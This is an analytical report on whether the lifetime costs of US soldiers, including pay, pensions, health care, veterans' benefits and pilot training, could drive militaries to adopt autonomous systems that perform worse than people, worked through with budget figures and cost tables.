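# Lifetime personnel costs and the fielding of autonomous military systems that perform worse than people

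## The claim and where it came from

The lifetime personnel cost of a soldier, sailor or pilot is everything the government spends on that person, from recruitment to the last payment. It includes pay, bonuses, training and health care, as well as a pension and veterans' benefits that continue long after the person leaves the service. Since the early 2000s, some American officials, officers and defence analysts have argued that this cost will lead armed forces to replace people with machines. A stronger version of the argument is that they will do so even where the machine does the job worse. Most of the public evidence is American, because the United States publishes the most about its defence spending.

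### The $4 million soldier

The argument's most quotable number comes from Tim Weiner's *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to the Battlefield*, published in the *New York Times* on 16 February 2005. Weiner reported that the median lifetime cost of a soldier was about $4 million and growing, and he attributed the figure to a Pentagon study. In the next sentence he put the cost of a robot soldier at a tenth of that or less, at most $400,000, without citing a source. He also reported that the Pentagon owed its soldiers $653 billion in future retirement benefits that it could not then pay.

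Weiner did not name the study. An obvious candidate is *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, a report by Project Alpha, a team at US Joint Forces Command, which has since closed. Gordon Johnson, the official Weiner quoted at greatest length, led the command's robotics work and Project Alpha was his team, but nothing ties the $4 million to the report directly. Copies are hard to find. When a reader asked the U.S. Naval War College (2014) for one, the librarian searched the defence department's technical archive without success. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check which benefits the study counted or how it valued payments due decades later, and a comparison with current costs depends on both. The figure is also a median, so a single middle value covers both people who leave after one enlistment and people who retire on a pension after twenty years, who cost far more.

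Later repetitions added no evidence. Government Executive's *No Robots in TRICARE* (TRICARE is the military health programme) reprinted the passage on the day it appeared. Some years later, *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon*, a commentary on the website of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, repeated the ratio but applied it to a different cost. It said many robots now cost a tenth of what it takes "to put a human soldier in the field". Fielding a soldier costs much less than the lifetime total. The Fiscal Times' *How a New Army of Robots Can Cut the Defense Budget* (2013) gave the defence department's estimate for Afghanistan as $850,000 per soldier per year, with some outside experts as high as $1.2 million. A tenth of the department's estimate is $85,000, and a tenth of Weiner's lifetime figure is nearly five times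 that.

The evidence for the robot's cost is weaker still. *Military Robotics* (Finkelstein, 2007), a slide presentation by a robotics consultant whom Weiner had interviewed, reported that experts expected a humanoid military robot to cost between $400,000 and $1 million. The low end happens to be a tenth of $4 million, but it is a purchase price that excludes repairs, replacements and the people who look after the machine, whereas the $4 million covers a soldier's whole life. Finkelstein forecast only that by 2025 a humanoid's cost and supply burden might fall to a human soldier's level or below, a more modest claim than a tenfold saving.

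The advocates of 2005 did not expect to buy machines that performed worse than people, either. Johnson told Weiner that robots would do a better job than humans. In AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article from an association of military communications specialists, Johnson set three conditions for putting autonomous machines on the battlefield: they had to be at least as good as people, save lives by taking people out of danger, and cost less. Johnson said the military would have to reconsider if the savings did not appear. Taken at face value, those conditions rule out a cheap machine that performs worse than people.

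### The 2014 argument

Work and Brimley (2014) made the budget case for robots much more fully in *20YY*. Robert Work and Shawn Brimley were then running the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. The "YY" in the title stands for a year they chose not to predict.

Work and Brimley noted that guided munitions, which correct their own course towards a target, had spread from the United States to China, Russia, Iran and some armed groups. A crewed ship or aircraft that faces them has to be stealthy, fight from far away, or carry defences that can stop repeated salvos, all of which are expensive. The F-22 and F-35 fighters cost far more than the aircraft they replaced. Work and Brimley concluded that the United States could no longer replace its crewed platforms one for one.

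Rising personnel costs added to the pressure on the budget. Work and Brimley calculated that compensation per active-duty member, after inflation, grew by 57 percent between fiscal years 2001 and 2012, or 4.2 percent a year. Over the same period, military personnel's share of the base defence budget rose from 30 to 34 percent. They expected the total budget to stay flat or shrink, so they projected that personnel could take 46 percent of it by fiscal year 2021, even if growth per member slowed to its historical rate of 2.6 percent a year. That would leave less for new weapons, operations and training, and would probably lead to a force with far fewer active-duty people.

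A country with expensive soldiers can have fewer of them without using robots. Work and Brimley saw unmanned systems as "one potential answer" because they wanted the smaller force to fight at least as well as the larger one, and thought numbers would matter more once both sides had accurate weapons. With nobody aboard, each vehicle no longer has to be hard to destroy. The military can buy many cheap ones, send them in a swarm and accept that the enemy will destroy some, because only the swarm has to survive. A swarm weakens gradually as it loses vehicles, whereas losing one expensive crewed aircraft removes everything it could do.

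They conceded that some advanced unmanned systems might cost about as much to buy as crewed ones, in which case greater autonomy would have to save money on training, operations and total lifecycle costs. Like Johnson, they expected machines to improve. They called on planners to make the smaller force at least as effective as the old one, which is hard to reconcile with deliberately buying inferior equipment. They came closest to proposing such a purchase when they discussed swarms, in which each vehicle may be worse than a crewed platform while the group does the job as well.

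The emphasis shifted slightly as others repeated the argument. Work and Brimley named "operational necessity" first and costs second. CNAS's summary of *20YY* (2014) presented robots as a response to both. Weisgerber (2014) opened *Think Tank*, a report for Defense News, by saying that rapidly rising personnel costs and declining defence spending could together drive the Pentagon to replace humans with autonomous systems. This version is closest to the claim at issue here, and it is narrower than *20YY* itself.

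The report reached people with power over budgets. CNAS later described it as the intellectual foundation of the "third offset strategy", a Pentagon effort that Work drove as deputy defence secretary. But the strategy was meant to regain a technological lead over rival powers, so its adoption is poor evidence that the cost of pay and pensions influenced anyone.

Officials themselves sometimes connected manpower costs with unmanned systems. AFCEA's *Taking the Man Out of Future Unmanned Military Systems* quotes the defence department's plan for unmanned systems for fiscal years 2013 to 2038, which listed manpower as one of the largest cost drivers in the department's budget. In other cases a journalist supplied the motive. Popular Science's *Robots May Replace One-Fourth Of U.S. Combat Soldiers By 2030, Says General* covered an idea of General Robert Cone, who ran the Army's planning and training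 command. The magazine named the expense of humans, including a lifetime of medical care, as a major motivation, but acknowledged that this was "not explicitly stated". Cone's plan also required the Army to remain as effective with fewer people in each unit.

### Four links

The strong claim is that lifetime personnel costs lead militaries to field autonomous systems that perform worse than people. It depends on four assumptions, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

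1. People are expensive over a lifetime. Budget data and actuarial estimates can settle this.
2. The buyer of weapons feels that expense. A pension due in thirty years may never appear in the budget of the office that chooses between a crewed vehicle and an uncrewed one. Procurement records, and budgets up to the 2027 request, can show whether personnel costs enter the choice.
3. The buyer therefore accepts a worse machine. This calls for cases in which officials knew of a performance shortfall (the amount by which a machine does a task less well, less reliably or less safely than the people it replaces) and bought the machine to save on people.
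4. The armed forces tolerate the resulting failures and accidents as a pattern. One bad programme that the military later cancels would count against this, since cancellation is what intolerance looks like.

Weiner, and Work and Brimley, give figures for personnel costs. They mostly assume that buyers feel those costs, although the department's own plan gives the assumption some support. They offer almost no evidence that buyers accept machines that perform worse than people, and Johnson's conditions point the other way. Because the writers who made the budget argument never argued this second half of the claim, the evidence for it has to come from procurement histories and accident records.

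All four also depend on the machine being cheaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* quotes an official named Hoffman who doubted this for larger aircraft. Removing the ejection seat and displays saves money, Hoffman said, but the owner then has to pay for the communications that keep the aircraft under control, and for near-term uses "it's a wash". If that is right for a given aircraft, any saving has to come from something other than the hardware.

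### Automated, remotely piloted, autonomous

Writers on this subject often use "robot" for machines that need very different numbers of people. An automated system follows rules that its designers fixed in advance. For example, the close-in defence guns on warships have an automatic mode in which they can detect and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an operator. A remotely piloted aircraft, such as the MQ-9 Reaper that the US Air Force used in Afghanistan, has no one aboard, but a crew on the ground flies it.

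An autonomous system carries out a task, once started, without step-by-step human control. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) uses nearly the same definition. The US Navy's CARACaS, for example, is a kit of sensors and software that lets an ordinary boat detect other vessels, react to threats and move with similar boats while avoiding collisions. Read literally, the definition also covers the ship's gun, though the gun works out less for itself. It applies a fixed procedure to a narrow kind of target, while the boat has to choose a course among moving vessels. Finkelstein placed supervised autonomy between remote control and full autonomy, and many military machines belong in that category.

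These distinctions matter to the cost argument because a remotely piloted aircraft still needs a paid pilot. The defence department conceded in its plan that its unmanned systems needed a significant amount of manpower to direct them and analyse what they collected, and it called for more automation for that reason. The military's purchase of thousands of remotely piloted aircraft therefore does not show that it saved thousands of salaries.

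### Three ways to be worse

A machine can be less effective than a person, achieving less of the task even when everything works. In 2005 Finkelstein was telling the Pentagon that a robot able to look, think and fight like a soldier might take until 2035. A machine can also be less reliable, breaking down or failing to finish more often. Weiner described a 142-mile Pentagon-sponsored race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004 in which all 15 driverless vehicles crashed or failed within four hours. Finally, a machine can be less safe, harming people it should not. Johnson addressed the question of what happens if a robot destroys a school bus instead of the tank parked nearby, saying that the military would not entrust a robot with that decision until it was confident the robot could make it.

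Evidence that a system falls short on effectiveness, reliability or safety is weak evidence that it falls short on the other two. Evaluators test effectiveness by giving people and machines the same task and comparing the results. They assess reliability from records of breakdowns and completed missions, and safety from accident rates and investigations of who was hurt. A system can do worse on one measure and better on another. A bomb-disposal robot may be slower than a technician and break down more often but still be much safer, because an explosion destroys a robot instead of killing a person. An uncrewed aircraft may crash more often than a crewed one and kill fewer people on its own side, but put people on the ground at greater risk. Swarms are harder to assess because a single drone will perform worse than a crewed aircraft, but a swarm may not perform worse than a crewed force of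 equal cost.

### Other reasons to buy the machine

Buyers have several motives besides personnel costs that would lead to the same purchases. People inside the programmes most readily mention sparing lives. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, told Weiner that no decision maker wants American lives at risk and compared robots to body armour: "It's a moral issue. And cost comes in." In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Makers of ground robots ask for better sensors and communication links*, Cliff Hudson, the coordinator of the Pentagon's ground-robot programme, counted every robot lost in the field as a soldier's life saved. Sean McCafferty, an Army major, wrote a monograph on how a growing aversion to casualties affects the need for military robots. Johnson also made a strategic argument, that enemies hope to wear down American public support one death at a time and that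 destroyed machines would not have that effect.

Endurance and speed are different kinds of reasons for fielding autonomous systems, because the machine may outperform the person on both. It needs no sleep, and networked machines may react faster than any human operator. Militaries can also want large numbers of machines for reasons unrelated to pensions, as the war in Ukraine suggests. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, argues from Ukrainian experience that wheeled robots beat humanoid ones on cost, endurance and survivability. The cost comparison is between two machines, so the cost of a soldier's pension would not change it.

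A shortage of recruits is another reason to want machines. Finkelstein listed the availability of personnel alongside their cost, and mentioned changing demographics. Shortage and cost overlap, since a service that cannot fill its ranks will raise pay and bonuses, but a ministry with money and no volunteers would want machines even if each soldier cost little. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*, reports that the former minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants an assault without infantry within a year. A country at war could want that to spare its soldiers or because it has too few, with lifetime costs playing little part.

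The jobs that machines take first can help show whether a buyer is more worried about lifetime costs or casualties. A buyer worried about costs should start with work that employs many people for long careers, most of it dull and fairly safe, while one worried about casualties should start with the most dangerous work, however few people do it. In early 2005, by Weiner's account, several hundred American military robots were digging up roadside bombs in Iraq, searching caves in Afghanistan and standing guard at weapons depots. Of these jobs, only guard duty looks much like one that someone would automate to save on salaries.

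## What a service member costs over a lifetime, and who pays

The lifetime cost of service members is the easiest part of the argument to check, because the US government publishes most of the figures. However, no single account covers the whole cost of a soldier. The Army pays wages, allowances and a yearly charge towards the pension. The defence department's health accounts pay for medical care during service. The Treasury sets money aside for retirees' health care after 65. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a separate cabinet department, pays disability and medical benefits after people leave, often for decades.

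Together these costs came to $600 billion in the President's budget request for 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Defense and National Security*, a page from the agency that analyses budgets for Congress (CBO for short). The accounts from which the services pay their people hold about a third of that. In the White House's *Department of War* (2026), the military chapter of the budget request for fiscal year 2027, the administration asks for $190.8 billion for those accounts, including $56.6 billion for the active-duty Army. (The defence department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, and fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.)

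### Pay and the pension charge

An Army sergeant holds pay grade E-5, the fifth of nine enlisted grades. The Department of War's *Military Composite Standard Pay and Reimbursement Rates Fiscal Year 2027* lists average basic pay for the grade as $51,488. That is about half of what the Army's personnel account spends on a sergeant in a year. The rest goes on housing and food allowances, special pay and bonuses, moves between bases, the employer's share of Social Security tax, and the pension. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, a briefing for Congress on the military pay raise, notes that other defence accounts pay for health care, discounted groceries on base, tuition assistance and subsidised child care. The housing and food allowances are tax-free, so part of their cost is revenue that the Treasury never collects.

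Until fiscal 1985, the defence department paid each year's pensions out of that year's budget. Since then, it has paid an accrual charge for each person serving, setting money aside now for a benefit due later. The charge goes into the Military Retirement Fund, which earns interest and pays the pensions.

Actuaries set the charge as a percentage of basic pay, which they call the normal cost. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, gives the definition that the department's Board of Actuaries uses. It is the share of basic pay that would finance the benefits of a group of new entrants, if the department paid it into an interest-bearing fund in every year they served. To work it out, the actuaries have to estimate how many of the group will stay long enough for a pension, what rank they will reach and how long they will live. They also have to discount the payments, which means replacing each future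 sum with the smaller one that would grow to meet it with interest. The calculation is then a single division:

normal cost = discounted value of the group's pensions ÷ discounted value of the group's basic pay

If a group's basic pay were worth $500 million on this basis and its pensions $101 million, the charge would be 20.2 percent. The Department of the Air Force's detailed budget request, *Military Personnel, Air Force* (2026), lists that as the actual rate for full-time members in fiscal 2027, down from 24.3 percent the year before. The rate for part-time members fell from 22.6 to 19.1 percent.

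The U.S. Code provides for a "single level percentage of basic pay", so the rate is the same for every rank. The Army pays about $10,400 for the sergeant (20.2 percent of $51,488), whether the sergeant will leave next year with no pension or stay for twenty years and draw one until death.

Air Force basic pay rises by 10 percent in the 2027 request, from $19.4 billion to $21.3 billion, but the pension charge falls from about $4.7 billion to $4.3 billion because the percentage charged drops by four points. At the old percentage, the charge would have been about $5.2 billion. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit M-1* (2026), a line-by-line table of personnel spending, shows the same pattern in the Army, where officers' basic pay rises from $9.7 billion to $10.2 billion while the pension charge on it drops from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion. The percentage depends on assumptions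 about interest, pay growth and retention, and probably also on how many members have the newer and cheaper pension, so it can change without affecting what a given retiree receives. The services' pension bill falls in a year when their wage bill rises, which counts against the view that pension costs are pushing them towards machines.

Under the older pension plan, a retiree receives 2.5 percent of average basic pay over the three best-paid years for each year of service. Someone who retires after twenty years gets half of that average, and people who leave earlier normally get nothing. Those who joined from 2018 onwards have the Blended Retirement System, which pays 2 percent for each year, or 40 percent after twenty. In exchange, the government puts up to 5 percent of basic pay into a savings account that members keep if they leave, and pays a mid-career bonus to those who agree to stay.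 A sergeant first class (E-7) who retires after twenty years, and whose three best years averaged $77,285, the 2027 average for that grade, would receive about $38,600 a year under the older plan and about $30,900 under the newer one.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Approaches to Changing Military Compensation* describes the reform as shifting some benefits from deferred pay to cash. The reform also brings some of the cost forward, because the services pay the savings contributions immediately from their personnel accounts. This effect is small, since the Air Force expects to spend about $391 million on matching contributions in 2027, compared with a pension charge of $4.3 billion.

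The Treasury, rather than the services, pays for pension rights that members earned before the accrual system began. Much of the $653 billion in future retirement benefits that Weiner described as a Pentagon debt was therefore probably never going to come out of the Pentagon's budget.

### Health care before and after 65

The department's price list puts current health care at $14,677 a year for each active-duty member, families included. Of this, $8,519 is for military hospitals and clinics and $6,158 is for private care. The department's health accounts pay for this care, so the Army saves nothing on health care in its own personnel account when it removes a sergeant's post.

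Health care after 65 works much like the pension. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays first, and the military's TRICARE programme then covers most of the rest. The government funds the military's part in advance through an accrual charge of $8,658 for each person serving, whether private or general. The services used to pay this charge, but since fiscal 2006 the Treasury has paid it directly from its general fund.

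A soldier can retire from the Army before the age of 40, and the government sets no money aside for the retiree's health care until 65. The Department of Defense's rulebook for estimating workforce costs, *Estimating and Comparing the Full Costs of Civilian and Active Duty Military* (2013), also known as DoD Instruction 7041.04, classes this care as a liability that the department takes on today and pays for when retirees receive treatment. Analysts who want to include it have to use the benefit's current yearly cost as a proxy.

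### Veterans' benefits

The rulebook also lists what other agencies typically spent each year on military personnel and retirees when it was published in 2013. The Department of Education spent $0.4 billion, the Department of Labor $0.2 billion, the Treasury $2.5 billion and VA $72.8 billion. Congress gave VA a total budget of $445.5 billion for fiscal 2026, 21 percent more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Veterans Affairs FY2026 Appropriations* (2026).

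Of that sum, $312.3 billion was mandatory spending, which existing law requires. The best-known example is disability compensation, a monthly tax-free payment for an illness or injury that military service caused or made worse. The law fixes who qualifies and how much they get, and the appropriations committees have "little or no discretion" over the total. Most of VA's medical spending is discretionary, which means that Congress decides the amount each year. Congress funds both in a different bill from the one that pays for weapons.

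The Army's budget does not include the cost of these benefits while soldiers are earning them. The Congressional Budget Office's *Accounting for Federal Retirement and Veterans' Benefits* (2019) explains that the government records the payments when it makes them, so each year's deficit omits the long-term cost of that year's decisions. If the Army recruits another thousand soldiers this year, most of the disability payments will fall to later administrations.

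*Accrual Accounting for Veterans' Benefits* (Woodward 2026), a CBO working paper, estimates that under current policies an accrual charge for veterans' benefits would be about $90,000 a year for each active-duty member. That is well above a sergeant's basic pay and more than eight times the sergeant's pension charge. For the 1.34 million active-duty members in the 2027 request, the charge would total about $121 billion a year. The administration puts total military personnel costs for 2027 at $205.1 billion, including the Treasury's payments for health care after 65, so the charge would raise the total by more than half.

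For a choice between people and machines, the relevant cost is the one that future service will add. Woodward's figure is much closer to that than the result of a cruder method, dividing VA's budget by the size of the active-duty force, which gives about $337,000 per member for fiscal 2026. VA's budget includes payments for people who served in Vietnam and Iraq, and recruiting fewer soldiers next year would not reduce those payments.

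### One sergeant in fiscal 2027

The costs of one Army sergeant add up as follows. The pension line is 20.2 percent of basic pay, and the line below it is the rest of the Army's total.

| Cost of one Army sergeant (E-5) | Dollars per year | Who bears it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic pay | 51,488 | Army personnel account |
| Pension accrual charge | 10,401 | Army personnel account |
| Allowances, special pay, moves and other items | 40,164 | Army personnel account |
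| **Army's own total** | **102,053** | |
| Health care after 65, accrual charge | 8,658 | Treasury |
| **Composite rate** | **110,711** | |
| Current health care | 14,677 | Defence department health accounts |
| Veterans' benefits, if charged as they accrue | about 90,000 | VA, in later years |
| **Total** | **about 215,000** | |

The Army pays 47 percent of the total. The defence department as a whole pays 58 percent, including the Treasury payment that counts towards its budget, and VA will pay the rest.

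The department charges different customers different amounts for a year of the same sergeant's work. Another part of the department pays $102,053. A civilian agency pays $116,730, because its bill includes current health care. A foreign government buying military services pays $125,388, because the law on arms exports requires it to cover "the full cost to the United States Government", but even this price does not include veterans' benefits.

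The $90,000 is an average over all ranks. Disability compensation depends on the severity of a veteran's injuries and on family circumstances, not on rank, so applying the average to a sergeant is more reasonable than it would be for pay or pensions. The kind of work probably matters more than rank, and the average doesn't reflect that an infantry sergeant is more likely to come home injured than one who processes payroll.

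Several costs are still missing:

- recruiting and training
- health care for retirees under 65
- schools for members' children, discount groceries, child care and family support
- the Treasury's payments for disabled retirees who draw a full pension as well as VA compensation
- job training from the Department of Labor and school funding from the Department of Education
- the tax that the government forgoes on allowances

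Woodward's estimate covers disability and health benefits, so college tuition under the GI Bill may belong on the list too. Adding these items would push the total above $215,000. Replacing the sergeant with a machine would not reduce all of these costs, though. The department's rulebook separates costs that vary with the size of the workforce, such as pay, from those that stay fixed in the short run, such as base groceries and day-care centres.

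### Testing the $4 million soldier

Multiplying the yearly figures by years of service gives a rough check on the lifetime cost that Weiner reported in 2005.

| Years of service | Army's own account | Defence department | Whole government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $0.41 million | $0.50 million | $0.86 million |
| 10 | $1.02 million | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| 20 | $2.04 million | $2.51 million | $4.31 million |

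The twenty-year total does not confirm Weiner's $4 million, because that figure was a median and most soldiers serve far less than twenty years. CBO describes those who complete a military career as a "small minority". The Air Force had about 254,000 enlisted members at the end of fiscal 2025 and recruited about 30,000 that year, which implies an average stay of a little over eight years. Eight years of the sergeant's costs come to about $1.7 million. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 70 percent since 2005, so Weiner's figure would be close to $7 million today, well above the twenty-year total.

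The table simplifies by treating a soldier who stays for twenty years as an average sergeant throughout. If a soldier instead spends two years as an E-3, three as an E-4, and five each as an E-5, E-6 and E-7, the total cost to the whole government rises to about $4.5 million. This is only slightly more than in the table because veterans' benefits and both health charges are the same in every grade.

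The accrual charges matter more, because they are averages over people who will collect very different amounts. Over that career the Army would pay about $231,000 into the retirement fund. If the soldier retired under the newer plan and lived another forty years, the pension would come to about $1.2 million at today's prices. The fund can afford this because it earns interest and most of the people the services pay in for never draw a pension. Counting the actual pension instead of the retirement charges raises the career total to around $5.5 million. For someone who leaves after four years, the pension charge overstates the cost, but the charge for veterans' benefits may greatly understate it. A soldier who loses a leg in the second year of service receives compensation for life, and four annual charges of $90,000 would cover little of it.

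A reasonable rough estimate of the lifetime cost of a soldier who makes a career of the Army is $4 million, but that is much too high for a typical soldier.

The lifetime total is also hard to compare with a machine's cost, because a machine takes over a post that the Army might fill with half a dozen people in turn over twenty years. The yearly cost of keeping the post filled, with deferred benefits charged as they accrue, is the better comparison. For a sergeant's post, that cost is about $215,000 to the government and $102,000 to the Army's own account.

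### The composite rate and the full cost

The composite rate is the defence department's standard figure for the yearly cost of a service member of a given rank, which its analysts must use in budget and management studies. It does not cover every cost. The document that sets the 2027 rates warns that the rate is not "the fully-burdened cost of military personnel for workforce-mix decisions", meaning decisions about whether soldiers, civilian employees or contractors should do a job.

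The warning is there because budget staff use the rate to estimate how much money the personnel accounts will require next year, plus the Treasury's payment for health care after 65. The rate therefore leaves out costs that fall on other accounts or in other decades. The fully burdened cost includes them, and someone deciding whether a post should exist at all needs that larger number.

DoD Instruction 7041.04 sets out how analysts should estimate the full cost of manpower. They sort costs by who pays, the defence department or another agency, and by whether the costs vary with the size of the workforce, stay fixed in the short run, or fall due later without advance funding. The last group includes veterans' benefits and health care for younger retirees. Analysts are also supposed to count the full cost of manpower in independent cost estimates for new weapons and in analyses of alternatives,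 the studies that compare ways of meeting a military need before the department chooses one. An analysis that compares a crewed vehicle with an uncrewed one should therefore price the crew at more than the composite rate.

However, "full cost" has two meanings in the instruction. Estimates "normally address costs to the DoD", and analysts don't calculate the cost to the whole federal government unless someone asks for it. Only the government-wide calculation includes veterans' benefits. An analyst can therefore follow the rules, report the full cost of a crew, and leave out about $90,000 a year for each member. The services use composite rates when they draw up their budgets, as the same instruction directs.

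The department built an online calculator, the Full Cost of Manpower tool, to estimate these costs. GAO reviewed the method in *Human Capital* (2013) and found that it had improved but was still patchy. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office told the auditors that it would neither require other offices to use the tool nor monitor whether they did. Several offices had already built their own tools. Some officials doubted that colleagues knew the method applied to more than bringing contractors' work in-house. GAO also criticised the use of one average training cost for everybody, from infantrymen to aviators.

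Some of these problems proved less serious than GAO feared. The cost-assessment office compared the calculators and reported in 2017 that the Army's and Navy's gave results similar to its own. Other problems have persisted. In December 2020 the deputy secretary of defence ordered an update of the instruction to achieve "comprehensive fully burdened personnel cost estimates", but by June 2025 the department had neither finished it nor given a new date.

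The Reserve Forces Policy Board, which advises the defence secretary on part-time forces, objects in *Requiring the Use of Fully Burdened and Life Cycle Personnel Costs* that the calculator leaves out reservists and gives only a single annual cost for an active-duty member. The board also wants the fully burdened cost to include buying equipment, construction and research. That might suit a comparison of full-time with part-time units, but it would muddle a comparison of people with machines, because equipment would then appear on both sides. The board's objection to the annual figure is more useful here, because an official who wants to know a soldier's lifetime cost has to work it out from that figure.

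### What reaches the people who choose

Veterans' benefits are the largest deferred cost of a soldier, but they barely affect the officials who choose between people and machines. The benefits are missing from the Army's personnel account, the composite rate and the standard full-cost estimate. Officials may well know about them, and under department policy they should understand what manpower costs the government as a whole, but they cannot spend the savings in veterans' benefits that would come from using fewer people.

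Suppose a machine could do a sergeant's job for ten years at a total cost of $1.5 million, including purchase, repairs and the people who look after it. Removing the sergeant's post would save the Army's personnel account $1.02 million and the defence department $1.25 million, so the machine would cost more than either budget saved. Removing the post would save the government as a whole $2.15 million. If money alone decided the matter, the Army would keep the sergeant, even though the machine would save taxpayers money. The Army therefore has less reason to automate than it would if it paid the full cost of the sergeant. This weakens the claim that lifetime costs drive the services to accept poor machines, since the services leave a large part of those costs out of their calculations.

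Congress could change that by charging the services for veterans' benefits, as it already does for pensions, but it has not yet done so. With such a charge, the sergeant would cost the Army's own account about $192,000 a year instead of $102,000. The Congressional Budget Office (2019) expected that the more formally such measures entered the budget process, the more likely decisions would be to account for long-term effects.

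However, deferred costs still count towards the defence budget even when the Army's account omits them. The Treasury pays for retirees' health care after 65, but the payments, $14.3 billion in the 2027 request, are part of the department's discretionary total. The services pay the pension charge from their own accounts. Senior officials who divide one total between people and weapons therefore face a substantial trade-off, at $125,388 a year for a sergeant. Work and Brimley based their argument on personnel's share of the base defence budget, which never included VA's spending, so their case does not depend on veterans' benefits.

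Defence officials could in principle spend much of what a soldier costs on machines instead, but not the part paid by VA. If the Army cut 10,000 sergeants, its personnel account would need about $1.02 billion less each year. The Treasury's charge would fall by $87 million, and current health care costs by up to $147 million. If the defence total stayed fixed, officials could in principle move all of that into buying machines. The government would also avoid about $900 million a year in future veterans' benefits, but officials could not spend that money on machines because it was never in a defence account.

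## Recruiting, training and retention costs

The $215,000 a year for a sergeant leaves out recruiting and training. The services pay those costs only when someone leaves and they need a successor. The cost of replacing a person has three parts:

replacement cost = recruiting + training + output lost while the successor learns

The total cost of recruiting, training and retaining someone is small for a job that takes a few weeks to learn, but for a fighter pilot it can exceed what the Air Force would pay that pilot over a twenty-year career.

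### Replacing a pilot

In 2019 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, published estimates of what the Air Force spends to train one pilot for each type of aircraft. Hollings (2023), in *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?*, converts them to 2023 dollars. Training an F-16 fighter pilot costs $6.8 million, an F-22 pilot $13.2 million, and a C-17 transport pilot $1.3 million.

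Recruiting adds little to the cost of training an F-16 pilot. Lieutenant General Gina Grosso, then the Air Force's manpower chief, told a House subcommittee that the service had no problem attracting new aviators, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The High Cost of the Pilot Shortage*. The Army would have to spend roughly $86,000 on bonuses to gain one more enlisted recruit, and even that amount would add about 1 percent to the F-16 training cost.

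Lost output is harder to price. Breaking Defense points out that new aviators take years to gain the experience of the mid-career pilots who are leaving. If a new pilot does half the work of an experienced one for three years, and a year of the experienced pilot's work is worth $250,000 (a guess at what the Air Force pays for it), the loss is $375,000. That brings the replacement cost for an F-16 pilot to about $7.2 million. Both assumptions are rough, but they barely change the total because training is so expensive.

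Departures matter more when a squadron is short of experienced pilots who can teach. The Mitchell Institute's *Want Combat Airpower?* (2025), from a think tank that campaigns for air power, describes experienced pilots as crucial to developing new ones. A dissertation published by RAND (2024) describes squadrons with too few experienced pilots to absorb the newcomers that senior leaders want to send them. Each departure from such a squadron also slows the learning of the pilots who remain, and the formula omits this cost.

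Some official figures overstate the loss from pilot shortages. Grosso said that a shortage of 1,211 fighter pilots at the end of fiscal 2016 amounted to a $12 billion capital loss, or about $10 million per pilot. That is close to the $11 million she quoted for a pilot of the newest fighters, but many of the missing pilots would have flown older aircraft. At RAND's figure of $5.6 million per F-16 pilot, in 2018 dollars, the same shortage would amount to a loss of $6.8 billion.

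Even so, training makes a fighter pilot's post very expensive. A new Air Force pilot owes ten years of service after flight school. Spread over those years, F-16 training costs about $680,000 a year, more than three times what the sergeant costs the whole government in a year. Unlike veterans' benefits, this training comes out of the Air Force's own budget. If personnel costs push any military buyer towards machines, the pressure should be strongest for fighter pilots' posts.

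### Paying pilots to stay

A cheaper response is to keep pilots who are already trained. For fiscal 2026 the Air Force offers up to $50,000 a year to aviators who sign on for another three to twelve years, for a maximum of $600,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Offering Bonuses up to $600K for Aviators to Stay in Service*. The Air Force says in *Air Force announces FY26 aviation bonus* that it has raised the rates for shorter contracts, particularly for fighter, bomber and U-2 crews.

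The $600,000 understates what it costs to keep one more pilot, because some of the people who take the money would have stayed anyway. If the bonus changes the mind of one taker in ten, the Air Force pays ten bonuses, or $6 million, for each pilot it actually keeps. The break-even share is the maximum bonus divided by the cost of training a replacement:

| Aircraft | Training cost per pilot (2023 dollars) | Share of takers whom the bonus must persuade |
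| --- | --- | --- |
| F-22 fighter | $13.2 million | 5% |
| F-16 fighter | $6.8 million | 9% |
| C-130J transport | $3.0 million | 20% |
| C-17 transport | $1.3 million | 45% |

The bonus pays for itself among fighter pilots even if it persuades very few to stay, but it has to persuade nearly half of C-17 pilots, so a smaller bonus makes more sense for them. RAND economists make more detailed calculations of this kind. Tong, Mattock and Asch (2021), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Special and Incentive Pays for Career Enlisted Aviators*, modelled each enlisted aircrew specialty separately to find the efficient level of special pay. Asch (2025), in *Improving the Efficiency of the Military Compensation System*, favours tying such pay to a promise of further service, as the aviation bonus does.

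Bonuses have not ended the Air Force's pilot shortage. The Mitchell Institute estimates that the service has been short about 2,000 pilots for more than twenty years, and that over half of the missing pilots are fighter pilots. Airlines compete for the same people, so the bonus needed to keep them rises when airlines are hiring. *Retaining U.S. Air Force Pilots*, by Mattock, Hosek and colleagues, examines this problem. The Air Force has not been able to train enough new pilots to end the shortage either. In September 2024 a senior general said that none of its ideas had got it to its goal of 1,500 new pilots a year.

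### Training a drone pilot

Moving pilots to the ground cuts the cost of training, the largest part of the cost of replacing them. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that training a pilot for remotely piloted aircraft costs 95 percent less than conventional pilot training. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9 drone, helped pay for the brief.

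The Air Force did not get this saving at first. It took experienced pilots out of crewed squadrons and retrained them for drones in about three months, but it had already trained these pilots at great expense. As demand for drones grew, it could not move enough pilots without worsening the shortage of pilots for crewed aircraft. In 2010 it created a separate career for drone pilots, with its own course and much more use of simulators.

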